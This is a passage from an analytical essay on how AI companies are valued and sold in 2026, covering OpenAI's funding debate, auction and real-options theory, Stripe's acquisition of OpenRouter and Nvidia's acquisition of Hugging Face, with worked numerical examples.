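The calculation for Hugging Face assumes ten years of uninterrupted growth, which is less likely when customers can leave easily. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to generative AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to January 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*. ChatGPT's own traffic still grew if total traffic rose by more than 34%, but its share fell unusually fast for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The same article, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses.

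Traffic is a loose guide to revenue, and OpenAI's paying customers look more loyal. PitchBook (2026) estimated OpenAI's revenue retention at about 115%. At that rate, a company that needs to grow by 46% a year has to get the other 31 percentage points from new customers. At 80% retention, it would need 66 points from them.

Business customers have strong reasons to shop around. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and that together they made up 74% of its revenue. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each, so it is well worth having an engineer test a rival's model. Routers make switching easier because they let a customer send the same request to another developer's model without signing a new contract.

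### Suppliers who also compete

Many AI companies buy their most important input, the AI model, from a rival. Cursor built its business on models from developers such as Anthropic, which sells a competing tool, Claude Code. City AM put Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion early in 2026. Such a supplier can raise its prices or give its own product the newest model first.

Model developers face the same problem with computing. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, mostly for computing, according to leaked accounts that Rolfes cites. Microsoft also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue and sells its own AI assistant. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to cap the revenue share at $38 billion through 2030. Morningstar estimates the cap will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion, and says OpenAI could not reach positive free cash flow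 without it. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which owns the rival model developer xAI. Rolfes notes that a temporary discount on that contract contributed to the first operating profit Anthropic forecast.

A buyer can allow for this risk by assuming a lower margin or requiring a higher return. In the steady-growth example, raising the required return from 10% to 14% cuts the multiple from 4.3 to 2.6. A buyer that makes the missing input itself faces less of the risk, so it can justify paying more than an investment fund. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may be an example, since SpaceX can supply the tool with xAI's models.

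### PitchBook's valuation of OpenAI

These assumptions were openly disputed in October 2026, when OpenAI was trying to raise money. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, or $1.43 trillion with it. Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. In PitchBook's newsletter *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026), Harrison Rolfes put the value closer to $1 trillion.

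Rolfes argued that the price was based on revenue OpenAI did not yet have. The $1.43 trillion was 20.4 times a run rate of $70 billion, the company's year-end target. Its run rate at the end of September was close to $50 billion, so it had to grow another 40% in three months to reach the target. Rolfes estimated that even if the run rate climbed steadily to $70 billion, revenue for all of 2026 would be about $37 billion, and the price would be nearly 39 times that.

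The other objection was about costs. In the second quarter OpenAI spent $2.84 for every dollar of revenue, more than in the first. At that ratio, if revenue grew by 40%, costs could grow by only 14% before the loss widened. OpenAI did not appear to be limiting its hiring either. PitchBook counted 8,000 staff in October, up from 4,500 in March.

Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that OpenAI responded to investors by pointing to a 77% rise in its run rate during the third quarter, and 107% for its business customers. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said growth had picked up after the launch of a new model in June. When reports that OpenAI had missed targets hit AI shares in April, the technology investor Gene Munster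 told Fortune (2026) that the reaction was "an example of over-analyzing".

OpenAI's growth between July and October favoured the optimists. In July, Rolfes calculated that OpenAI would need a run rate of about $49 billion to be worth $1 trillion at Anthropic's multiple, and described that as nearly doubling in 12 to 18 months. OpenAI reached that run rate in under three months. As a result, the annual growth it needs to reach $280 billion in 2030 fell from Rolfes's estimate of 75 to 80% to about 50%.

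The gap between $1 trillion and $1.43 trillion also depends on accounting. Anthropic's multiple of 20.5 uses gross revenue, while the $50 billion for OpenAI is net. OpenAI's gross run rate was $68 billion. The table applies Anthropic's multiple to OpenAI in several ways, and two rows first convert the multiple to a net basis, using the 6 to 10% reduction in revenue that Axios reported and the 30% that Rolfes assumed in July.

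| Method | OpenAI's run rate | Multiple | Implied value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI net, Anthropic gross | $50 billion | 20.5 | $1.03 trillion |
| Both net, 6–10% reduction | $50 billion | 21.8–22.8 | $1.09–1.14 trillion |
| Both gross | $68 billion | 20.5 | $1.39 trillion |
| Year-end target, Anthropic gross | $70 billion | 20.5 | $1.44 trillion |
| Both net, 30% reduction | $50 billion | 29.3 | $1.47 trillion |

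The mixed comparison in the top row gives PitchBook's figure of about $1 trillion. Using the same basis for both companies gives figures from $1.09 trillion to $1.47 trillion, so revenue alone cannot settle the argument. The $70 billion target is also unclear because, as the forecasting firm FutureSearch points out, OpenAI's managers did not specify its accounting basis. If they meant gross revenue, OpenAI had nearly reached the target by September.

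Costs are a better reason for doubt. Applying Anthropic's multiple to OpenAI assumes OpenAI will one day have similar margins, but in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic made an operating profit while OpenAI spent almost three times its revenue. The multiple is also a few months old, and Anthropic's revenue has risen a lot since May.

Investors paid a price between the two figures. Deutscher reports that in early November they invested $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow. That valuation is 25 times the September net run rate. It is evidence of what some investors would pay for a small share, but it doesn't show that the growth will come.

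### The right to expand later

Discounted cash flow in this form assumes that the buyer commits to one plan, but a buyer can watch how a market develops and invest more only if it goes well. The economist Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" for such choices in 1977, by analogy with financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price.

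Suppose a startup's existing business is worth $100 million. Owning the startup would allow the buyer to spend $500 million three years from now to launch a much larger service. There is a one-in-four chance that the service will be worth $1.5 billion and a three-in-four chance it will be worth only $200 million.

- If the buyer has to commit now, the expected gain is 0.25 × 1,500 + 0.75 × 200 − 500 = $25 million, which is worth $18 million today at a 12% return.
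- If the buyer can wait and launch only in the good case, the expected gain is 0.25 × (1,500 − 500) = $250 million, or $178 million today.

The right to wait therefore raises the buyer's maximum sensible price from $118 million to $278 million. If the startup has $10 million of revenue, the multiple rises from about 12 to 28 with no change in the forecast.

Greater uncertainty also makes the right to wait more valuable, whereas in ordinary discounting it lowers value. Suppose the good outcome were $1.8 billion and the bad one $100 million, which leaves the average the same. The right to wait would then be worth $231 million instead of $178 million, because the buyer gains from the better outcome and avoids the worse one. This is a reasonable argument for paying high multiples in a field as unpredictable as AI.

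The argument can justify almost any price. Formulas for pricing financial options need the market price of the underlying share and a measure of how much it moves. Nothing comparable exists for a service that nobody has launched, so the buyer has to guess the chances and the payoff. If the $8.4 billion of Hugging Face's price above its last valuation bought an option with a one-in-four chance of paying off in five years, the payoff would have to be about $59 billion after costs. With a one-in-ten chance, it would have to be $148 billion. Nobody outside Nvidia can say which of these is closer to its thinking, if either is.

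A forecast of 46% growth a year already includes new products, so a buyer who adds the value of an option on those products counts the same growth twice. An option to expand justifies a high price only if the buyer must own the company to use it. Nvidia could sell chips to developers on Hugging Face before the deal, and its competitors can still do so afterwards.

The outcome of a single acquisition does not show whether the price was fair either, because most options of this kind should expire worthless even when buyers price them correctly. A large group of deals would be more informative, since a few big successes should cover the losses on the failures if the prices were fair. But only a handful of AI companies have sold for more than 50 times revenue, and even with fifty purchases that each had a 5% chance of a huge payoff, there is about a one-in-thirteen chance that none would succeed.

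## How rival bidders and scarcity raise the price

A growth forecast limits what a buyer can sensibly pay, but many buyers pay less than their limit. The final price depends on bargaining, and mainly on who else wants the company.

### The range of possible prices

The owners of a company will not normally sell it for less than its stand-alone value, because they could keep it instead. The buyer's limit, stand-alone value plus synergy, is higher if it would also lose business when a competitor bought the company:

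buyer's limit = stand-alone value + synergy + loss avoided by keeping the company from a rival.

Suppose a startup is worth $2 billion on its own, and three companies would pay at most $9 billion, $7 billion and $4 billion for it. If they bid openly, two drop out at $4 billion and $7 billion, and the third wins at a price near $7 billion, about $2 billion below its limit. The sellers get a scarcity premium of about $5 billion, the amount by which the price exceeds what the startup is worth on its own.

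The winner pays about as much as the runner-up was willing to pay. If the winner's limit were $20 billion instead of $9 billion, it would still pay about $7 billion, the runner-up's limit. Without the runner-up, it would pay about $4 billion, the next bidder's limit. If there were only one bidder, the price could fall anywhere between $2 billion, the least the owners would accept, and the bidder's limit of $9 billion. An even split of the gains would give $5.5 billion, but owners who were running out of money might accept little more than $2 billion.

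Many startup sales are private negotiations in which no bidder sees the others' offers. A buyer that believes a rival has offered $8 billion may pay that much even if the rival doesn't exist, so sellers and their bankers have good reason to tell journalists about other bidders.

Extra bidders raise the price because they make a strong runner-up more likely. Suppose each bidder's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $2 billion to $10 billion. With n bidders, the second-highest limit averages 2 + 8 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) billion dollars.

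| Number of bidders | Average price |
|---|---|
| 2 | $4.7 billion |
| 3 | $6.0 billion |
| 5 | $7.3 billion |
| 9 | $8.4 billion |

A third bidder adds $1.3 billion on average, while a tenth would add less than $0.2 billion.

Substitutes limit the price. If a bidder with a $9 billion limit could build a similar product for $1 billion, while losing $2 billion of profit in the meantime, it should not pay more than $3 billion for the startup. If every bidder had the same alternative, the price could not exceed $3 billion, however many bidders there were. A scarcity premium therefore requires both several buyers and a lack of good alternatives.

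Competition authorities can also lower the price by ruling out a bidder. If they blocked the $9 billion bidder in the example, the $7 billion bidder would win at about $4 billion, and the sellers would receive $3 billion less.

### Buying a company to keep it from a rival

Buying a company can save the buyer from a loss larger than anything it gains from the company itself. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed why in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), where they asked whether a monopolist would pay more than a newcomer for a patent on a substitute for its own product.

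Suppose an incumbent with no competitors expects profits worth $10 billion. If a newcomer buys a patent that lets it compete, prices fall, leaving the incumbent with profits worth $6 billion and the newcomer with $2 billion. The newcomer will bid up to $2 billion for the patent. The incumbent would lose $4 billion if the newcomer got it, so it can bid up to $4 billion, and it wins at a little over $2 billion.

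The incumbent generally outbids the newcomer if the monopoly profit is larger than the two firms' combined profits under competition. It usually is, because competition passes some of the profit on to customers. The incumbent may even buy a patent that it never uses.

This result does not always hold. If the newcomer would mainly serve customers whom the incumbent ignores, its profits might be worth $5 billion while the incumbent's are still worth $6 billion, and the newcomer would win. The purchase also does little to protect the incumbent if newcomers can enter the market another way, such as by buying a similar startup next month. And when several large companies face the same threat, each would prefer that another pay to remove it.

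Nvidia would want to avoid a rival chip designer owning Hugging Face and steering its developers towards other chips. A one-in-ten chance of losing $84 billion this way would justify the whole $8.4 billion that Nvidia is paying above Hugging Face's last funding valuation. But developers who disliked the steering could move to another hub, which would limit the loss.

Nvidia has since considered another purchase of this kind. On 10 October 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia was in early talks and might acquire Reflection AI, an open-source AI startup, or invest more in it. Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026) reported that Nvidia already had an $800 million stake and could take the staff and technology through a licence-and-hire deal without a lengthy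 regulatory review.

A bidder that already owns part of a startup has an advantage. If it owns 10% of a startup that is for sale at $5 billion, it pays only $4.5 billion for the rest, and it probably knows more about the business than other bidders do. Rivals that expect to lose may not bid, which leaves the sellers with a weaker runner-up and a lower price.

### The OpenRouter sale

OpenRouter's sale to Stripe is a clear recent example of a price rising quickly while several companies showed interest. OpenRouter raised $113 million on 28 May 2026 at a reported valuation of $1.3 billion, according to *Stripe Acquires OpenRouter*, an analysis by Boyton, founder of the deal advisory firm Acquiry. OpenRouter had fresh cash and fast-growing revenue, so its owners were under no pressure to sell.

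Reports of a sale followed within two months. On 20 July, Hsiao's *OpenRouter's rumored sale shows the value of AI 'middle layer'* (2026) relayed a report that OpenRouter had discussed selling itself to a larger technology company for several billion dollars. Lessin wrote in *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups* that bankers had called to ask about a record nine suitors. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) also mentioned "a wealth of suitors".

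The figure of nine suitors comes from talk among bankers, and a suitor may be only a company that made a phone call. *OpenRouter Bidding Sparks Router Frenzy*, an August article from The Information's AI newsletter, reports a claim by the head of Requesty, a router startup with five staff, that at least 25 companies had approached it in about two weeks. It warns that many such contacts never lead to serious talks. Databricks is the only company besides Stripe that the article names as having discussed buying OpenRouter.

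OpenRouter's neutrality may also have kept some bidders away. OpenRouter (2026) promised after the sale to keep every model on an equal footing. A model developer would have struggled to make that promise convincingly, and its rivals might have withdrawn their models. Stripe sells no models, so OpenRouter was probably worth more to Stripe than to a company like OpenAI.

On 23 July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10 billion. *Stripe in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10bn* (Dina, 2026) described the talks as preliminary and noted that a rival bidder could still emerge. By 16 August, the reported price had dropped to more than $7 billion and could still change, according to *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026).

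Stripe announced its agreement to buy OpenRouter on 19 August, and reports of the price then ranged from $7.5 billion to more than $8 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, The New York Times gave the lower figure and said $1.5 billion would go to the founders and $6 billion to investors. The investors' share is about 37 times the $164 million that OpenRouter had raised in total. Stripe (2026) announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase.

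Competition between bidders should raise the price, but the reported price fell from $10 billion to between $7 billion and $8 billion in four weeks. The $10 billion figure may have been an opening demand, may have included staff awards, or may have come from someone who wanted other bidders to pay more. Stripe's bargaining position also improved over those weeks, because Ramp, which sells expense-management software, and Cursor both launched their own routers in late July.

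If competing bids set the final price, another company must have been willing to pay around $7 billion, but the press has not identified one. The owners may instead have refused to sell for less because they expected OpenRouter to be worth that much on its own soon.

### The multiple Stripe paid

Published multiples for the deal differ because they use different prices and revenue figures. PYMNTS's *Stripe’s OpenRouter Bid 70 Times Company’s Annual Revenue* bases its multiple on the July price of $10 billion and revenue of $140 million. Boyton uses the same revenue but a price of $7.5 billion, which gives a multiple of 53.6. By varying the revenue from $110 million to $170 million and the price from $7 billion to $10 billion, Boyton gets multiples from 41 to 91.

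The table uses the two main revenue estimates. The last column uses gross profit of about $100 million a year, since serving customers cost OpenRouter 28.5% of its revenue, according to PYMNTS.

| Price | Revenue of $50 million (March) | Revenue of $140 million (July) | Gross profit of $100 million (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 billion (May funding round) | 26 | 9 | 13 |
| $7 billion | 140 | 50 | 70 |
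| $7.5 billion | 150 | 54 | 75 |
| $8 billion | 160 | 57 | 80 |
| $10 billion (July talks) | 200 | 71 | 100 |

The July revenue is the better base because it is closest to the date of the agreement. OpenRouter has not published its revenue, and the July figure comes from one unnamed person quoted by Efrati and Palazzolo and from a Sacra estimate cited by Boyton. The growth rate is easier to check. Efrati and Palazzolo reported that revenue had nearly tripled since April. According to Boyton, OpenRouter handled 25 trillion tokens a week in May, and in August the company said it handled more than 10 trillion a day. That is an increase of more than 2.8 times, which is consistent with the reported revenue growth.

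OpenRouter's price has risen 5.8-fold since May, from $1.3 billion to $7.5 billion, and revenue growth explains a large part of the rise. Revenue rose 2.8-fold between March and July, while the ratio of price to revenue rose 2.1-fold, from 26 to 54. At the May multiple of 26, OpenRouter would have been worth about $3.6 billion in July. The other $3.9 billion needs another explanation, such as control, synergy, competition between buyers or a mistake. This split is approximate, because revenue was probably already above $50 million when the investors agreed to the May valuation. If it was $70 million, the May multiple would be 19, and OpenRouter would have been worth only $2.6 billion in July at that multiple.

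Under the assumptions used for Hugging Face (a 12% required return, a final multiple of 6 and no cash for ten years), a price of $7.5 billion requires revenue to grow 39% a year, reaching $3.9 billion in ten years. If revenue tripled again in the first year, growth of 28% a year would be enough after that. Both rates are below the 46% a year that Nvidia's price requires of Hugging Face.

The same target looks harder to reach when measured in customer spending. OpenRouter charges most customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credits and does not mark up tokens. At that rate, its $140 million of revenue implies that customers spend about $2.5 billion a year through it. To earn $3.9 billion at the same fee, it would have to handle about $71 billion a year, one and a half times Anthropic's run rate in May 2026.

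### Whether routing becomes a commodity

A target like that depends on customers still paying 5.5% in ten years. In *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the business may be heading for commoditisation, where customers see all routers as interchangeable and choose on price alone. Albergotti thinks this may suit Stripe, since OpenRouter could then focus on customer relationships instead of the margin on each request.

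There is already evidence that routers are becoming a commodity. During Stripe's talks with OpenRouter, a ten-person router startup called Concentrate AI cut its prices to what the models themselves cost and dropped its card-processing fee, according to *OpenRouter Bidding Sparks Router Frenzy*. It can afford this because it buys model access in bulk at a discount. Databricks launched a router in June, Meta is developing one, and the cloud company CoreWeave and the software company Palantir have their own. Customers can also leave OpenRouter easily because its interface follows the same format as OpenAI's.

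Defenders of the purchase reply that OpenRouter's position between customers and model suppliers is valuable even if its software is easy to copy. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls OpenRouter a strategic control point because it influences which suppliers get the work and shows buyers all their usage and costs in one place. Stripe already handles payments for model suppliers, so it would serve both buyers and sellers. The venture capital firm a16z, which had invested in OpenRouter and so gained from the acquisition, stresses how hard it is to run such a service reliably at scale. It expects OpenRouter to get better at choosing models as it learns more about customers' needs.

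Boyton adds that customers who leave have to rebuild the system that switches them to another supplier when their current one fails. This is inconvenient, but large customers that spend millions on models could do the work themselves, and a rival router could do it for smaller ones.

If Albergotti is right, OpenRouter's own fees will shrink and Stripe will have to earn its return elsewhere. Forrester also places most of the value in Stripe's wider business, so both arguments depend on synergy. As a rough estimate, a 12% return on the $7.5 billion price, with cash flow growing 4% a year, would require $0.6 billion of cash flow next year. Boyton puts Stripe's average take at about 0.36% of the payments it handles. If routing earned nothing and all the benefit came from extra payments, Stripe would need to process about $167 billion more a year, even if it kept the whole 0.36% as cash. That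 is about 9% of the $1.9 trillion it processes now, and 67 times what customers spend through OpenRouter.

Payments alone are therefore unlikely to be enough. Stripe also sells software that bills customers by usage, and it bought the billing company Metronome in January 2026. An AI company that uses both products could see what each customer pays and what that customer's requests cost, and might pay a good deal more than 0.36% for this. The main uncertainty in the deal is whether it would pay Stripe, since Ramp and others are building similar tools.

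### Four explanations of a high price

A price far above what past sales would suggest can have several causes, and more than one can apply to the same deal. Each cause should lead to different results after the sale.

When several buyers want a company they cannot easily replace, the winner has to outbid the runner-up, which pushes the price close to what the company is worth to the winner. The winner should then roughly break even. If scarcity justified the price, the acquired company should keep its position for years rather than be copied within months, and the losing bidders should pay more for the next-best companies or fall behind.

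If expected growth explains a high price, the buyer is paying for revenue that the company has yet to earn. The price should be high even with one bidder, because owners who expect the growth will not sell for less, and investors in funding rounds should pay similar multiples. Revenue should then grow about as fast as buyers expected, at least on average over many deals.

The winner's curse affects bidders who are all estimating the same value. Suppose a startup is worth exactly $5 billion to each of nine bidders, whose estimates are right on average but typically miss by about $1 billion in either direction. On average, the highest estimate will be about $6.5 billion and the second-highest about $5.9 billion. If everyone bids up to their own estimate, bidding stops at about the second-highest, so the winner overpays by about $0.9 billion on average. With three bidders, the second-highest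 estimate is the middle one, and the winner pays the right price on average. A careful bidder would lower its bid to allow for this, and lower it more when there are many rivals.

Richard Roll argued in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986) that managers' overconfidence could explain takeovers even if they created no value. Managers who value a listed company below its market price do not bid, so bids come mainly from those who have overestimated its value. Roll's hypothesis predicts that when a deal is announced, the buyer's shares will fall, the target's will rise, and their combined value will not increase. Winners of bidding contests should also do worse afterwards than the losers, a prediction researchers can test with listed companies.

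**Overvalued shares.** *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions* (Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 2003) assumes that managers are rational and that the stock market makes mistakes. A buyer can then gain by paying with overvalued shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $10 but are really worth $6. It buys a startup worth $100 million for $150 million, paid with 15 million new shares. The combined business is worth $700 million, or $6.09 for each of the 115 million shares, so the existing shareholders gain even though the buyer paid 50% too much. Had it paid cash, their shares would be worth only $5.50. If this explanation is right, high multiples should go with payment in shares, and the buyer's shares should later do badly as the market corrects itself.

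The table sets out the evidence that would point to each explanation.

| Explanation | Before the sale | Buyer's shares at the announcement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Several serious bidders, few substitutes | Little change | The company keeps its position, and rivals pay more for alternatives |
| Expected growth | Similar multiples in funding rounds | Little change | Revenue grows as fast as the price assumed |
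| Overestimation | Many bidders, a value that is hard to judge | Fall | Profits disappoint, and losing bidders do better |
| Overvalued shares | Buyer pays in its own shares | Little change or a fall | Buyer's shares do badly for years |

Both scarcity and the winner's curse make the price rise with the number of bidders, so nine bidders would be consistent with either. A fall in the buyer's share price also does not prove that the buyer overpaid. In the patent example, the incumbent's value drops from $10 billion to about $8 billion when it buys the patent, but it would have dropped to $6 billion if the newcomer had won. If investors had not noticed the threat, the shares would fall even though the purchase was sensible.

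OpenRouter's sale partly fits all four explanations. Interest in smaller routers jumped once Stripe's talks became public, as one would expect if routers were scarce, but other companies launched routers quickly, which suggests that the software is easy to replace. OpenRouter's customers and its records of which models they choose for which tasks are more likely to be scarce. Revenue had nearly tripled in about three months, which supports the growth explanation. The business was three years old and in a market where prices change monthly, so bidders could easily have overestimated its value.

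Stripe also paid mostly in shares. Investors valued it at $159 billion earlier in the year, and if the shares were worth a quarter less, the sellers received about $5.6 billion, or 40 times revenue. But Stripe had an ordinary reason to avoid cash, because the $7.5 billion price is more than twice its free cash flow for 2025. Stripe's shares don't trade daily, so outsiders can't see a market reaction to the announcement and will have to judge the deal mostly by OpenRouter's later fees and customers. Nvidia's shares do trade daily, but the $12.93 billion Hugging Face deal is so small relative to the company's value that ordinary market movements would hide any reaction to it.

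## What buyers pay for users and developers

Stripe was probably paying mainly for OpenRouter's existing customers, since rivals can copy routing software quickly. A buyer can estimate the value of such customers from how much they spend and how long they are likely to stay. That estimate is much harder to make for a platform like Hugging Face, where most of the 18 million users probably pay nothing.

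### Customer lifetime value

Customer lifetime value is the profit a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship, discounted to today, minus the cost of winning that customer. Let m be the yearly margin on the customer in dollars, r the chance that the customer stays for another year, i the discount rate and A the acquisition cost. If the customer pays at the start of each year, the company receives m now, expects mr/(1 + i) a year later, and mr²/(1 + i)² the year after that. The endless sum is

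lifetime value = m(1 + i)/(1 + i − r) − A.

Suppose a customer pays $1,000 a year for a service with a 70% gross margin, so the yearly margin m is $700. Four in five customers stay each year, the discount rate is 12%, and the company spends $500 on sales and advertising to win each customer. The customer is worth 700 × 1.12/0.32 − 500 = $1,950.

Retention has the largest effect on lifetime value. If the retention rate r rises by a tenth, from 80% to 88%, lifetime value rises by 42%, to $2,767. Raising the margin by a tenth adds 13%, and cutting the acquisition cost by a tenth adds less than 3%.

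If customers who stay also spend 15% more each year, the company's revenue retention, 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92, replaces r, and the lifetime value rises to $3,420. In this example, the formula stops working once revenue retention reaches 112%, because each year's payment is then worth at least as much today as the one before. PitchBook estimated OpenAI's revenue retention at about 115%, so anyone valuing its customers this way has to guess when their spending will stop growing so fast.

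When valuing existing customers, a buyer of the whole company doesn't subtract the cost of acquiring them, because the sellers have already paid it. Hugging Face's revenue comes mainly from cloud services, such as private versions of its hub and managed hosting for models, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*. Its annualised revenue of $150 million, at an assumed 70% margin, gives $105 million a year. Its existing customers are therefore worth about $370 million with 80% retention, or about $1.7 billion with 105% revenue retention, which is between 3% and 13% of the $12.93 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay. The rest of the price is for customers Hugging Face has yet to win, users who pay nothing, or benefits to Nvidia's own business.

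### Network effects and multihoming

A service has a network effect if each new user makes it more useful to the others. On a model hub, the effect runs mainly between developers, who visit for the models, and model makers, who upload their work to reach developers. A rival hub with equally good software would start with few models and few visitors, which is the usual reason for considering a large user base scarce.

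How fast a network's value grows with its number of users is disputed. Metcalfe's law makes the value proportional to the number of possible pairs of users. One million users form about 500 billion pairs and two million form about 2 trillion, so doubling the users would quadruple the value. Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006) that most of those pairs never interact. They proposed that value grows in proportion to n log n, so the same doubling would multiply it by only 2.1. Under Metcalfe's law, a buyer should pay far more per user for a large network than for a small one, but under the n log n rule only slightly more.

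Network effects also protect a platform less when its users multihome, meaning they use several competing platforms at once. Mark Armstrong analysed this in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006). A hub can charge model makers for access to developers who look for models nowhere else, but if most developers check two hubs, a model maker can leave either and still reach them.

Open models are especially easy to offer on several platforms at once. An open model is a set of files that its licence usually lets anyone copy, so its maker can post it on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Leaving Hugging Face takes developers some work, because a lot of existing software downloads models from it by default. Changing that default is tedious but not difficult.

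Free use further weakens the link between user numbers and value. Suppose 2% of free users eventually become customers worth $2,450 each before acquisition costs, and storage and computing for a free user cost $3 a year. At 80% retention and a 12% discount rate, that cost has a present value of $10.50, so an average free user is worth 0.02 × 2,450 − 10.50 = $38.50. If a promotion then doubles the user count but only 0.4% of the newcomers ever pay, each newcomer is worth minus 70 cents, and the company is worth slightly less than before.

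Free users can still contribute in ways that the calculation leaves out. On Hugging Face they upload models and datasets that attract paying customers. But the company doesn't own most of this material. In *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026), Eric Hartford, who created the open model Dolphin, complained that the platform never found a way for model makers to earn money from their work. Model makers therefore have little financial reason to stay if another hub offers them a share of revenue.

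### How dot-com investors priced web traffic

Investors in the late 1990s had to value hundreds of websites that had many visitors but no profit. Researchers later tested whether visitor numbers had affected share prices.

Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000), in *The eyeballs have it*, studied about 60 listed internet companies. Net income was a poor guide to their share prices, and companies with higher earnings tended, if anything, to have lower prices. Higher gross profit was associated with higher prices. Counts of visitors and page views explained some of the price differences that the accounts alone could not.

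Three business professors reached a similar result with 86 listed internet companies. Those with the most-visited sites had higher share values even if they were losing money, according to the University of Washington (2000), where two of the three taught. They also found that buyers paid considerably more to acquire sites with more traffic. But traffic was only weakly related to sales or sales growth. The professors suggested that traffic creates network effects and customer relationships, which lead to future growth that would not yet appear in sales. The same pattern would appear if investors and buyers overvalued traffic.

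Demers and Lev (2001), in *A Rude Awakening*, studied consumer internet companies before and after the crash of spring 2000. They reduced a long list of traffic statistics to three measures: reach, the share of all web users who visit a site; stickiness, how long visitors stay; and loyalty, how reliably they return. All three helped explain share prices in both 1999 and 2000, although by 2000 some analysts had declared that traffic no longer mattered. Companies that looked overvalued on Demers and Lev's model before the crash later had larger falls in their price-to-sales ratios.

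Investors therefore paid more for sites with more users, and kept doing so after the bubble burst. But these studies measure relative prices, so they cannot show whether any site was worth its price. Someone who bought a popular website at the going rate per visitor in 1999 would probably have lost most of the money within two years.

In *Valuing Customers* (2004), Sunil Gupta, Donald Lehmann and Jennifer Stuart compared the stock market values of Amazon, eBay, Capital One and the online brokers Ameritrade and E*Trade with estimates based on their customers. They used published accounts to forecast how many customers each company would gain, what margin it would earn on them and how long they would stay, then added up the customers' lifetime values to estimate what the whole company was worth. The estimates were reasonably close to the stock market's valuation for the two brokers and Capital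 One, but far below it for Amazon and eBay.

One possible reason is that the method values each customer separately. On an auction site such as eBay, every buyer makes the site more attractive to sellers, and the formula does not count that effect. It also leaves out businesses a company has not yet started, which turned out to be very important for Amazon. Five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and all five had survived the crash.

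Gupta and colleagues also found that a 1% improvement in retention raised the value of a company's customers by about 5%, while a 1% improvement in margin raised it by 1% and the same improvement in acquisition cost raised it by 0.1%. A buyer of an AI platform would learn more from how many of last year's users are still active than from total sign-ups, but companies usually announce only the total.

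### The Hugging Face deal

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. Its last funding round, in 2023, raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Deutscher lists the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm among the investors, Forlini lists Nvidia, and The Next Web's *Nvidia is reportedly in talks to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* adds Alphabet and IBM. Many of these companies compete with one another, and none had enough shares to control the platform.

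Late in 2025 Nvidia offered to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a valuation of $7 billion. The investment was more than Hugging Face had ever raised, but the company refused it. According to OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal*, which relays a Financial Times report, the company did not want a single dominant investor who could sway its decisions. Nvidia would have owned only about 7% of the company, but that would have made it the largest minority shareholder. The chief executive, Clément Delangue, has not confirmed the offer and told reporters that earlier coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality".

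Within a year the founders agreed to sell the whole company to the same investor. Delangue said they had become convinced over the summer that Nvidia was the right home for the platform. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in the announcement that Delangue had approached him. Delangue wants to reach 100 million users within a few years, and Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Axios that Hugging Face probably needed a richer owner to grow. The company had said it was close to making a profit, so it was not short of money.

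The higher price may also have helped. Deutscher writes that talks began only a few weeks before the announcement and that Salesforce, another existing investor, reportedly tried to buy the company. Salesforce is the only named rival bidder, and its offer, if it made one, is not public.

Nvidia reported the terms to the US securities regulator on 3 September 2026 and expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027. The payment to stockholders is about $11.9 billion, or 79 times annualised revenue. Including the staff retention programme raises the multiple to 86.

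The $7 billion offer is a more recent guide to Hugging Face's stand-alone value than the 2023 round. It equals 47 times annual revenue and leaves $4.9 billion of the payment to stockholders to be explained by control, growth since 2025 or overpayment. The offer may overstate stand-alone value, though, because Nvidia made it and may already have included a premium for influence over the platform.

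The revenue figure is uncertain too. Techzine's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* traces the $150 million to The Information, and Hugging Face, a private company, doesn't publish accounts. The multiple would be 108 if revenue were $120 million and 65 if it were $200 million. One-off sales could also distort the revenue figure. In late August, Hugging Face launched a robot duck that sold more than $5 million in five days. At that rate, a year's sales would be $365 million, more than twice the revenue from everything else the company sells.

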